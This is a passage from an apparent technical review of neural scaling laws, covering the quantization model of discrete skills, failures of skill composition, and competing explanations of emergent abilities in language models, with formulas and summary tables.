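*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that models, including Claude Opus 5, made substantially more errors when one prompt contained several tasks than when they got the same tasks one at a time, even if they solved each task reliably on its own. The paper attributes this to an implicit budget for reasoning. In a combined prompt, the models wrote fewer tokens of reasoning per task, although they had plenty of room for more, and they shortened the reasoning for every task by about the same factor. Errors increased most on tasks that need long solutions.

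This finding also matters for the joining step in Arora and Goyal's proof, which works only if a question gets no harder when others accompany it. That premise evidently fails for long reasoning problems, though it may still hold for cloze questions, which need only a short answer. If the paper's explanation is right, the models have the skills and can combine them, and giving them the tasks separately would avoid many of the errors.

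Other failures seem to depend on the training data. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier results in which larger models and more data led to success on unseen combinations, provided the training examples covered enough of the possibilities, but also evidence that coverage alone is not always sufficient. We therefore cannot assume that slingshot generalisation, the transfer between skills that Arora and Goyal infer from the scaling law, occurs on every kind of task.

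*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives an especially clear example of models failing to combine skills, though the models were small. Models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters had to apply two edits in a single call. For five of the six skills in the study, they carried out the second edit at least 99.9% of the time when given the correct result of the first. When they had to make both edits, the first appeared in 59%, 60% and 72% of outputs, in order of model size, but the second appeared in only 22%, 12% and 10%. Putting the word "then" between the two instructions raised the second edit's share by no more than three percentage points. The study's thirty pairs of edits appear to include every pair of skills in both orders. If so, differences in difficulty between the skills cannot explain the gap.

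## Discrete skills learned in order of frequency

Arora and Goyal's theorem allows a model's mistakes to fall on any skills, so a low loss never shows that the model has a particular skill. The quantization model instead assumes that every well-trained network learns the same skills in the same order. Anyone who knew that order could in principle work out from the excess loss which skills a network has. The quantization model also gives a possible reason why the loss follows a power law, which Arora and Goyal take as given.

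*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from three hypotheses. First, predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or not. One quantum might retrieve a fact, and another might carry out a step of arithmetic. Second, some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first, so a larger network learns the same quanta as a smaller one, plus some less useful ones. Third, the frequencies with which the quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law.

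### From frequencies to a scaling law

Let r be a quantum's rank on the list, starting with 1 for the most useful. The share of tokens that depend on quantum r is

p(r) = r^−(γ+1) / ζ(γ+1)

where ζ(γ+1) is the sum of r^−(γ+1) over all ranks, so that the shares add up to 1. If γ is 0.34, for example, text calls on the thousandth quantum about 22 times less often than on the hundredth.

In the simplest version, each token depends on exactly one quantum. Its loss is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

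L(n) = a + (b − a) Σ p(r) ≈ a + [(b − a) / (γ ζ(γ+1))] · n^−γ

where the sum runs over the ranks above n, and an integral approximates it. The constant a is the floor, and the excess above it is proportional to n^−γ. No single quantum produces a power law. Each one causes a small drop, and the sizes of the drops follow from the frequencies.

Michaud and colleagues derive a law for parameters by assuming that every quantum takes up the same amount of a network's capacity. A network with N parameters can then hold a number of quanta proportional to N, and the excess falls as N^(−γ). For data, they assume that a network needs a fixed number τ of examples to learn a quantum. A corpus of D tokens contains D·p(r) examples of quantum r, so the last quantum with enough examples has a rank proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(γ+1)). The excess then falls as D^(−γ/(γ+1)). This exponent is smaller than γ because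 each further quantum is rarer than the one before, so doubling the data less than doubles the number of quanta learned.

When a network sees each token only once, more data also means more training steps. If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p(r), the exponent is again γ/(γ+1). The result also holds under some changes to a and b. For example, if a token's loss before learning is −log p(r), as it would be when guessing by frequency, the power law only gains a slowly changing logarithmic term.

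Marcus Hutter proposed a similar mechanism in 2021, and Michaud and colleagues call his model arguably the closest earlier work. In Hutter's version, a learner acquires a feature the first time it occurs in the training data. If feature frequencies follow a power law, the learning curve does too on average, but the curve for any one training set varies widely by chance. Requiring many examples instead of one makes the curve steadier. Michaud and colleagues also added the law for parameters and tested the idea on real networks.

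### Five hundred parity tasks

They first built a dataset with known quanta. Each input consists of 100 random bits and a marker that selects one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network has to determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones, without being told which three. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with γ = 0.4, so the most common subtask makes up about a third of the inputs and the rarest about one in 17,000.

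The networks were small, with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask, the loss stayed level and then dropped quickly. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most frequent subtask to the least, so the average loss fell smoothly and approximately followed a power law. Michaud and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the amount of data or the size of the network, though the results for size were noisier.

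The choice of task helps to produce abrupt learning. Knowing two of the three bits does not help predict whether the total is odd, so learning part of a subtask does not improve the network's accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that abrupt steps can combine into a smooth power law in data built for the purpose, but it does not show that the same is true of language.

Even here, some of the exponents disagreed with the theory. The predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29, but the measured one was 0.45. Networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected, with learning time growing as p^−0.81 instead of p^−1, which alone would raise the prediction to 0.35. Some of the remaining gap is probably because the loss reaches zero once a network has learned all 500 subtasks, while the derivation assumes an endless supply of rarer ones. The measured data exponent was also higher than predicted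 when γ was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect that they stopped training before the networks had learned every subtask possible, since the number of subtasks eventually learned grew with the data about as predicted.

### Single tokens in the Pythia models

The language experiments used Pythia, a family of openly published models trained on about 300 billion tokens from a public text collection called The Pile. They recorded the loss of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on each of about 10 million test tokens.

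Token losses near zero are by far the most common, and larger language models have more of them, but the remaining losses spread over a wide range. Tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits (about 3.5 to 7 nats) contribute most of the average loss. This distribution contradicts the simplest version of the model, in which every token has a loss of either a or b, so the distribution would have two peaks. It is weaker evidence against the hypotheses themselves, because b may differ between quanta and many tokens are hard to predict even for an ideal reader.

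Michaud and colleagues then tracked the loss on individual tokens across model sizes. They call a token monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several, borrowing the genetic terms for traits that depend on one gene or many. The loss on a monogenic token should drop at a single model size, and the loss on a polygenic token should drop at several. They found examples of both, but for most tokens the loss dropped at several sizes. If the hypotheses are right, most tokens are polygenic, although the derivation treats them all as monogenic.

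The derivation still holds in this case if the quanta contribute additively, because the average reduction in loss is still a sum over quanta, each weighted by its frequency. It works less well if a token needs several quanta at once, as a text-piece in the skill graph does. With γ = 0.34, if each token needs one quantum, a network that has learned the first 1,000 quanta lacks the right one for about 8% of tokens. If each token needed eight independently drawn quanta, the network would lack at least one for 48% of tokens.

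It is also uncertain whether the apparently monogenic tokens are in fact monogenic. Michaud and colleagues had only one training run at each model size, so a sharp drop in a token's loss from one size to the next could be an accident of that run. Wang and colleagues did see drops in single-token losses recur under a different random seed, but those drops occurred during training, not between model sizes.

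### Grouping tokens by their gradients

To find out what a language model's quanta might be, Michaud and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss on each token. The gradient describes how a small change in each parameter would affect that loss. If a network uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, the same parameters should matter for both, and the gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers compared the gradients of every pair of tokens and used a standard clustering algorithm to group tokens with similar gradients.

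The method needs a lot of computation, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model and to 10,000 tokens on which that model's loss was below 0.1 nats. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a sequence from earlier in the passage, because these are very common and the method grouped them poorly. Many, but not all, of the resulting clusters made sense. One contained the next numbers in numerical sequences, so its tokens followed the same rule even though the numbers differed. Most clusters contained a single token, repeated in contexts where it usually appeared for the same reason. For instance, in a separate model trained on children's stories, one cluster contained the commas that follow phrases such as "One day".

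If the clusters correspond to quanta, a log-log plot of their sizes against their ranks should have a slope of −(γ+1). The average loss of the Pythia models fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so Michaud and colleagues predicted a slope of −1.08. They measured −1.24 and estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider the two values compatible.

The uncertainty may well be larger than that. On the parity data, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The result also depends on the number of clusters chosen, so the researchers tried many values and measured the slope of the outer edge of all the curves together. They measured it between ranks 100 and 1,000, where the clusters are tiny. If the model had learned 1,000 quanta with the predicted frequencies, a sample of 10,000 tokens would contain about twelve uses of the hundredth most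 frequent quantum and only one of the thousandth.

### Which exponent belongs in the theory

The predicted slope of −1.08 has a more basic problem. In the theory, the loss above the floor falls as N^−γ, but Michaud and colleagues got the exponent 0.083 by fitting the total loss. Using 0.083 as γ assumes that the floor is zero, meaning that a perfect model could predict every word.

A floor in the loss makes a power law look flatter. If only a quarter of the loss depends on model size, an exponent of 0.34 for that part looks like about 0.085 in the total. The Chinchilla law has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters. Applied to the six Pythia sizes behind the fit, with 300 billion training tokens, it gives total losses that a simple power law fits with an exponent between 0.08 and 0.09. The close match with the 0.083 measured on Pythia is partly luck, since the Chinchilla and Pythia models differ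 in their text and tokenizers. But the Pythia measurement is still what we would expect if the true γ were about 0.34.

The table shows what each value of γ implies in the simplest version of the model, and the implications differ greatly. One row uses the finding by Gu and colleagues that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152. In the quantization model, that exponent equals γ + 1.

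| Basis for γ | γ | Slope of use frequencies | Predicted data exponent | Increase in quanta that halves the excess | Excess left after a million quanta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss of the Pythia models | 0.083 | −1.08 | 0.08 | 4,200 times | 30% |
| Frequency threshold for facts | 0.152 | −1.15 | 0.13 | 96 times | 11% |
| Sizes of the gradient clusters | 0.24 | −1.24 | 0.19 | 18 times | 3% |
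| Chinchilla law, parameter term | 0.34 | −1.34 | 0.25 | 8 times | 0.8% |

With γ = 0.083, halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta, and therefore parameters. With γ = 0.34, it would take about eight times as many. The measured slope of −1.24 lies between the predicted slopes of −1.083 and −1.34, slightly nearer the second, but the clustering is uncertain by 0.2, so the measurement can't establish which is correct. It is weak evidence that the frequencies follow a power law of roughly the right steepness.

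The data exponent provides a separate test of the quantization model, which requires it to equal γ/(γ+1). For γ = 0.34, this is 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 in the Chinchilla law. Michaud and colleagues compared the two exponents across many published studies and judged the results too messy to support or contradict their model. Besiroglu and colleagues' later re-fit of the Chinchilla law is less favourable. Its parameter exponent of 0.35 predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37, and the model doesn't allow the data exponent to exceed the parameter exponent.

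However, the parity networks also broke this rule. Their skills were discrete by design, yet their exponent for training steps was 0.45, above the γ of 0.4. So a data exponent that is too high may only mean that the theory is wrong about how long networks take to learn rare skills.

### How long a rare skill takes

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review a model from 2024 in which the learning time can be calculated exactly. The 2024 model, also by Nam and co-workers, starts with the parity functions ready-made and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, which stand for two layers of a network. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other. While both are small, almost nothing happens, and then growth speeds up until the skill nears full strength. If a skill with frequency p starts at a fraction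 s₀ of its full strength S, the fraction at time t is

s(t) = 1 / [1 + (1/s₀ − 1) e^(−2Spt)]

The skill reaches half strength at time ln(1/s₀ − 1)/(2Sp), which is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency p, as Michaud and colleagues had assumed. After the researchers calibrated the model on one skill, it closely matched the times at which an ordinary two-layer network learned the others. But the parity functions are built into the model, so it doesn't explain how a network discovers a skill.

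The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers commonly train language models with the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task should have taken ten times as long to learn, but took only about twice as long. Performance on it began to improve rapidly when the network had finished learning the frequent task, a pattern the researchers call the Domino effect.

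The Geometry model represents each task as a direction in the space of the network's parameters, and the network's skill at a task depends on how far its parameters have moved in that direction. If there are two tasks, one frequent and one rare, and the optimiser uses only the sign of each gradient component and changes every parameter by the same amount, the frequent task determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. The rare task then determines the signs, and the network learns it at full speed. The delay in learning the rare task is therefore the same however rare it is. Under plain gradient descent, the delay grows in proportion to the task's rarity, and under Adam it lies between these two cases. The Resource model is simpler and treats the parameters as a shared supply for which tasks compete. In the Domino model, the simplest of the three, the network learns skills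 strictly one at a time.

This could explain why rare subtasks took less time than expected in the parity experiment, which also used Adam. If learning time in language models also grew as p^−0.81, γ = 0.34 would give a data exponent of 0.31 instead of 0.25. That lies between the 0.28 in the Chinchilla law and the 0.37 in the re-fit. The 0.81 comes from very small networks, so the optimiser is only a plausible source of the mismatch.

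In practice, the learning of different skills may overlap. Liu and colleagues tried frequency slopes of −1, −2 and −4 in the Geometry model. They saw clear one-by-one learning only when the frequencies fell steeply from task to task, and then only for the first few tasks. The estimates for language, between −1.08 and −1.34, are near the shallow end of that range, so a language model probably learns many quanta at the same time.

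### When parameters and data are both scarce

Michaud and colleagues derived separate laws for networks that are short of parameters and networks that are short of data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a joint law, based on later work by Michaud, for models that train repeatedly on a limited amount of text. With U for the number of different tokens in that text, the law is

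L(N, U) = E + [A/N + B/U^(1/(1+γ))]^γ

The expression in square brackets is one divided by the number of quanta the model learns. Suppose a small model has room for 1,000 quanta and the text contains enough examples for 10,000. The model learns about 909. If additional text provides enough examples for 100,000 quanta, the model still learns just 990. With the same additional text, a model with room for 100,000 quanta would go from learning about 9,100 to learning 50,000. The additive Chinchilla formula has no such interaction, so it predicts that the extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for both models.

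Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million different tokens. The benefit of extra text grew with model size. They also fitted a variant called SoftQ, which adds an adjustable constant that controls how sharply one shortage gives way to the other. The table shows the typical error of each law in nats.

| Law | Fitted constants | Error on all 20 combinations | Error when predicting the largest text budget | Error on another group's runs |
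|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla form | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Law from the quantization model | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The law from the quantization model has the fewest constants and roughly half the error of the Chinchilla form. This is good evidence that parameters and data limit each other, but little evidence about whether skills are discrete, because a smooth theory in which the scarcer resource matters most could give much the same curves. Xu and colleagues mention that a concurrent paper on expressivity-aware scaling laws derived the same properties.

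The SoftQ fit gives another estimate of γ. Its data exponent for very large models is 0.125, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.14, so halving the excess loss would take about 130 times as many quanta. But this estimate is uncertain because the runs were so far above the fitted loss floor. The floor is only 0.31 nats, far below that of the Chinchilla fits, and the largest model still had a loss of about 3.3 nats on the smallest text budget.

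### Hidden steps or smooth improvement

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. Predictions of most tokens improve gradually, and the researchers concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden steps. This objection is serious because the theory can explain any smooth curve as many small jumps on a "polygenic" token, one whose prediction depends on many skills. Gradual improvement therefore cannot be evidence against the theory.

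Some theories explain scaling without discrete skills. In Sharma and Kaplan's, a network approximates a smooth function on a low-dimensional surface, and the surface's dimension determines the scaling exponent. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* combines this approach with the quanta. It uses percolation theory, which studies how connected clusters form, to model natural data as either one dominant low-dimensional surface or separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. The loss follows a power law in both cases, so a power law in the loss is not by itself evidence for discrete skills.

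Nam's formula suggests that discrete and smooth learning may differ only in degree. In that model, a skill's strength passes through every intermediate value, and the change looks abrupt only if the rise is short compared with the wait before it. A skill that starts at a millionth of its full strength takes about a third as long to rise from 10% to 90% as it takes to reach half strength. For a skill that starts at a thousandth, the ratio is nearly two-thirds, so few observers would call its rise a jump.

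More direct evidence requires dividing the loss more finely. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2026), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra separated a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average obscures. The quantization model predicts these hidden breakthroughs. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat cite this result as a reason to examine more than the average loss, but they warn that a sudden improvement on a task need not mean that the network has acquired a single reusable skill. It may have acquired several at once, or completed one it had already partly learned.

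### Skills that build on other skills

The quantization model also treats the quanta as independent, with frequency alone deciding the order in which they are learned. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy, in which some quanta depend on others, might be more realistic. A network uses a prerequisite whenever it uses the skill that builds on it, so the prerequisite is at least as frequent and would usually be learned first even if frequency alone decided the order. This agrees with the checkpoint studies in which composite tasks mostly emerged with or after their parts. But the order can change if one skill is much harder to learn than another, or if the network can learn the composite task directly.

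Minniti and colleagues (September 2026) revise the model to allow for this. They define a quantum's demand as the share of examples that require it, and its conditional complexity as how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned. For example, computing the eighth power of a number may be hard for a network to learn directly but easy once it can square. Examples that require the same missing quantum push the parameters in the same direction, so the total push is proportional to demand. The time to acquire a quantum is then proportional to its conditional complexity divided by its demand.

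Experiments on new versions of the parity tasks tested the idea. With 64 independent tasks, the network tended to learn the more frequent ones earlier (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time). The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical drop on a single task. In another set of 32 tasks, each task combined its own parity with one that all the tasks shared, and the answer was "no" only if both parities were odd. The loss on one such task levelled off at about half a bit before it fell sharply. Half a bit is the average loss for a network that has learned only one of the two parities, because it knows the answer when that parity is even and has to guess, with a loss of one bit, in the half of cases when it is odd.

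The order of learning also depended on the data. When questions about composite tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as questions about their components, the network learned the components first. When the composite questions were five times as frequent, it learned most of the composites first, apparently without using the components. So networks may learn the same set of skills in different orders. This makes it harder to infer from a network's loss which skills it has learned, unless the networks being compared were trained on similar text.

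Minniti and colleagues also drop the assumption that every quantum needs the same number of parameters. If the number grows as r^δ, the exponent for parameters is γ/(1 + δ) instead of γ. With δ = 0.5, the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 would imply a γ of 0.51 and a slope of −1.51. The slopes in the table above depend on δ being zero, but nobody has measured δ for language. In the parity experiments, where the researchers also assumed that δ was zero, the fitted exponents for parameters were within 6% of the theory. For data, they were off by 10% to 27%, and the fit used only the middle part of each training run.

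For a less artificial case, the researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to turn numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They extracted 13 candidate quanta from saved versions of the network and built a simpler model around them. The simpler model has about 36% of the transformer's parameters and matches the transformer's top choice of next word 85% of the time. Quanta that appeared later in training tended to be less frequent, as the theory predicts, although the extraction method did not require this. The researchers have not yet tried the method on natural language or checked whether a second training run would produce the same quanta.

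The candidate quanta were weak on numerals with zeros inside them, such as 3002, where the transformer made its largest errors. Minniti and colleagues therefore wrote a short program for the task, divided it into 20 quanta and trained a network with that structure. They used that network's internal signals as extra training targets for an ordinary transformer. The transformer's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 94.7% overall, and from 61.7% to 89.0% on numerals with zeros inside. The researchers chose the skills in this experiment instead of discovering them in a network.

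## When a smooth fall in loss brings a sudden gain in ability

Three-digit addition is a standard example of an ability that seems to appear suddenly. Berti and colleagues quote figures from a 2022 study by Ganguli and others, in which a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. The overall loss falls smoothly across these model sizes.

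A sudden gain in ability could come from how researchers score answers, from multiplying the success rates of many steps, from a single skill that smaller models lack, or from a threshold in the network of connections between skills. These explanations differ in how well we can use small models to predict what larger ones will do.

### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that most reported jumps in ability come from the choice of score. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scores. One gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and the other only if its answer matches the target exactly, so neither gives credit for getting closer. Part of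 this pattern may reflect how often tests use those two scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, the share of answers that matched exactly rose sharply at the largest size. The researchers then rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of digits someone would have to change, insert or delete to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved gradually with size.

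They also wrote more test questions. A test of 100 questions cannot measure an accuracy of 0.1%, because a model with that accuracy will get every question wrong about nine times in ten. On the larger test, every model did better than chance, even under exact matching. The number of model sizes tested matters too. In the three-digit example, no model falls between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual rise over that range would look like a sudden jump.

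Berti and colleagues raise several objections. Edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The graph for the larger test has a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed how they scored LaMDA, a family of Google models, jumps disappeared on only three tasks. On four others, including French-to-English translation, Wei and colleagues had found jumps even with partial credit.

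Even with partial credit, a score may not rise in step with the underlying success rate. BLEU, a common score for translation, rewards matching sequences of up to four words, so it still favours getting several words right in a row. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that the choice of score can create a sudden jump in measured ability, and that it probably explains much of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. There is less evidence that it explains jumps in other abilities.

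### Multiplying the success rates of many steps

Exact matching has this effect because the model must get every step right, so the probabilities of success at each step multiply. If a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. The table shows the result for ten steps.

| Success rate on one step | Steps right out of ten, on average | Success rate on the whole task |
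|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Schaeffer and colleagues combine this rule with a scaling law. If the loss on each step is (c/N)^a, where N is the number of parameters and c and a are constants, a step succeeds with probability exp(−(c/N)^a), and the task succeeds with probability

exp(−n(c/N)^a)

Increasing the number of steps n in the formula has exactly the same effect as increasing c, though the paper does not mention this. On a logarithmic scale of model size, a longer task therefore shifts the success curve to the right without making it steeper. For any number of steps, going from 10% to 90% success requires the loss per step to fall by a factor of about 22. If that loss fell with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, this would take nearly 9,000 times as many parameters, so the gain would be gradual. The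 gain can still look more sudden on a longer task within a limited range of model sizes, because the smaller models score almost zero.

The addition figures imply a much faster improvement. The negative logarithm of accuracy fell from 4.6 to 2.5 to 0.22, giving an exponent of 0.78 between the two smaller models and 0.93 between the two larger ones. The number of digits in the answer does not affect these exponents. With an exponent of 0.9, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% takes about 30 times as many parameters. Three points are too few to confirm a power law, but one fits them fairly well. The improvement is smooth in this sense, but nobody could have predicted it from the average loss, whose excess falls much more slowly.

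The assumption that errors are independent is also an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. They found that GPT-3's accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, which agrees with the product rule. In other tasks, errors may cluster on the hardest questions, in which case the model would get more answers entirely right than the rule predicts. The rule would also fail for a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes.

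The explanation based on multiplying the success rates of a task's components resembles the scoring explanation, but the two differ in practice. A partly correct answer to an arithmetic problem shows that a model has made progress, whereas a program with one wrong line in ten may be useless. In such cases the jump in usefulness is real, even though every component improved gradually.

### A single missing skill

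The quantization model assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it. If so, a network that gains a skill can improve at once on every question that requires it, even when the test has one step and a continuous score. The monogenic tokens in the Pythia models may be an example, since their loss seems to drop at a single model size.

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner example in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*. They found both a gradual and a sudden improvement in the same network, measured by the same continuous score. They trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on series of points in five dimensions. Within a series, a fixed but unknown rotation (or reflection) turns each point into the next. Each input alternated between segments of several series, and each series had its own label, which changed from one input to the next. When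 a label reappeared, the network had to resume the series it marked.

The score was the squared distance between the predicted and actual points. It improved gradually throughout training on an uninterrupted series, but on the first point after a repeated label it stayed level and then improved sharply. The sharp improvement came after about 15 million training examples when there was one earlier series to recall, and after about 25 million when there were five. The network learned to predict the second point after the label much earlier than the first, although the label contains all the information needed to predict both.

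To explain the difference, Daniels and colleagues gave the network a wrong label. Late in training, this ruined its prediction of the first point but hardly affected its predictions of later ones. The network used the label to predict the first point, then used that point to work out which series it was in. The researchers also analyzed the network's connections and found separate circuits for predicting the first point and the later ones. The sudden gain therefore came from one mechanism that the network acquired late. They report a similar gap between the first and second words in a translation task, using saved versions of the language model OLMo.

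These jumps occurred during training, so they don't establish that ability would also jump between model sizes. Berti and colleagues describe a possible example across sizes, found by Yang and others (2025). In models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, Yang's group found components that turn words into abstract variables, which the models use to infer rules such as "the third item repeats the first". Four versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked robust components like these and did poorly on the task. The older GPT-2 models were also trained on different data, so size may not be the cause.

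*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports discontinuous changes in small models tracked with continuous internal measures. According to Berti and colleagues, the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found for learning invented biographies also appear in the loss on those biographies, where the way answers are scored cannot explain them.

### A threshold in a graph of skills

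In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) derive sudden gains in ability from the way skills connect. In their theory, a model learns concepts directly from text and builds skills out of concepts and simpler skills.

A graph connects each text to the concepts it involves. As in the theory of Liao and colleagues, the learner can acquire a concept from a text only if it already knows every other concept in that text. Suppose one text involves only fractions, another fractions and percentages, and a third percentages and interest. The learner acquires fractions first, then percentages, then interest. But if every text about annuities also involves mortality tables, and vice versa, it will learn neither.

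Engineers use the same procedure to repair damaged messages. A low-density parity-check code adds equations to a message, each involving a few of its symbols. If an equation contains exactly one missing symbol, the receiver can solve for it, and this may leave another equation with only one missing symbol. Texts correspond to equations, and concepts to missing symbols. Coding theorists have known for decades that this procedure has a threshold. It soon stops if there are too few equations, but adding slightly more lets it recover almost all the missing symbols.

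The threshold is easy to calculate for very large graphs. Let r be the number of texts per concept, and suppose that texts involve six concepts on average, as in one of Nayak and Varshney's examples. If a share x of concepts is still unknown, a text containing a given unknown concept has no other unknown concept with probability e^(−6x). Each concept appears in 6r texts on average, so the process stops when

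x = exp(−6r · e^(−6x))

With two texts per concept, the learner stops after mastering about 4% of the concepts. Just below 4.53 texts per concept, it masters about 18%, and just above 4.53, it masters nearly all of them.

**Choosing the size of the model.** Nayak and Varshney assume that the number of concepts a model can learn is proportional to its number of parameters, and that the number of texts is proportional to the number of training tokens. For a given amount of computation, a larger model has to train on less text. A model that is too small cannot learn enough concepts, and one that is too large has too few texts to learn them from. The best choice keeps the ratio of texts to concepts fixed as computation grows, so parameters and tokens should increase in proportion, which roughly matches the Chinchilla results.

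The theory doesn't predict the ratio of tokens to parameters, because that ratio depends on constants nobody has measured. Nayak and Varshney plot an example with 200,000 parameters per concept and 800,000 tokens per text. Chinchilla would then have 350,000 concepts and 1.75 million texts, or five texts per concept, slightly above the threshold. But 800,000 tokens is the length of several novels, far longer than the text-pieces in the skill graph.

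This part of the theory also seems to conflict with measured losses, which fall smoothly as training text increases. If a model's size stays fixed, the share of concepts it learns should leap when the text passes the threshold, and its loss should drop abruptly too. Keeping parameters and text in the best proportion avoids the problem, because the model then stays above the threshold at every size.

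The sudden gains come from the next stage, in which the model connects skills. Skills have levels, and a skill at one level requires some skills from the level below. The model can combine two skills directly if it has the prerequisites of both and the training text contains enough pairs of concepts that connect them. Nayak and Varshney then assume that combining is transitive, so a model that can combine irony with metaphor and metaphor with arithmetic can also combine irony with arithmetic. Under this assumption, the model can combine any set of skills connected by a chain of direct links.

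When links are rare, they form only small, separate clusters. Once the average skill has more than one link, a single cluster, called the giant component, begins to take in a substantial share of all the skills. If z is the average number of links per skill, that share g satisfies

g = 1 − e^(−zg)

For z below 1, the only solution is zero. A task that needs m skills succeeds if all of them are in the giant component, which happens with probability g^m. The table gives values for m = 5.

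| Average links per skill, z | Share of skills in the giant component, g | Minimum success rate on tasks with five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 4 | 98% | 90% |

Doubling the links per skill from 1.5 to 3 raises success on five-skill tasks from 7% to 74%. Multiplication also contributes to this jump. At 1.5 links per skill, the giant component already contains 58% of skills, but the chance that it contains all five skills a task needs is 0.58 to the fifth power, or about 7%.

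Prerequisites make the rise steeper at higher levels. If two skills have three prerequisites each, a link between them depends on six lower-level skills. When 80% of lower-level skills are in their giant component, only 26% of the possible links at the next level are available (0.8 to the sixth power). At 98%, 89% are available. A level can therefore stay almost disconnected until the one below it is nearly complete, and then gain most of its links quickly.

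A task whose skills all come from one level should show a single sharp jump. If a benchmark's questions draw on a broad range of neighbouring levels, their jumps occur at different model sizes and average into a smooth rise. If the questions fall into separate groups, the score should rise, level off and rise again. In one example with 100 levels, 40% of questions centre on level 20, 40% on level 60 and 20% on level 95, so the score should level off near 40% and again near 80%.

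Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau suggests another jump is possible at a larger scale. This is reasonable if we know that the remaining questions need more advanced skills. Otherwise, a plateau could also mean that the remaining questions are badly written or that the model's design has reached a limit. Nobody has measured the levels of the skills in a benchmark, so one can choose levels to fit almost any rising curve. Transitivity is also untested in this form, and the earlier experiments in which models failed to chain two edits give some reason to doubt it.

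### Why the skill-graph theorem leads to gradual gains

Arora and Goyal expect "slow emergence" because their theory has no threshold at which competence jumps. They begin with a smooth fall in loss, assume that mistakes fall with it, and bound the error rate on combinations of skills by a function that also changes smoothly. Nayak and Varshney describe emergence in that framework as an increase in the size of the largest combination whose error rate is below a chosen target. Competence on combinations of any given size improves gradually.

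The two predictions conflict mainly over combinations of skills at the same level. Nayak and Varshney expect most of these combinations to become possible at about the same scale, so even an average over combinations would show the jump. Both theories allow smooth improvement in other averages. Arora and Goyal's theorem holds for any set of mistakes, so competence on one particular skill can jump while the average over skills changes slowly. In Nayak and Varshney's theory, benchmarks that mix many levels also improve smoothly.

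### Abilities that appear at a particular loss

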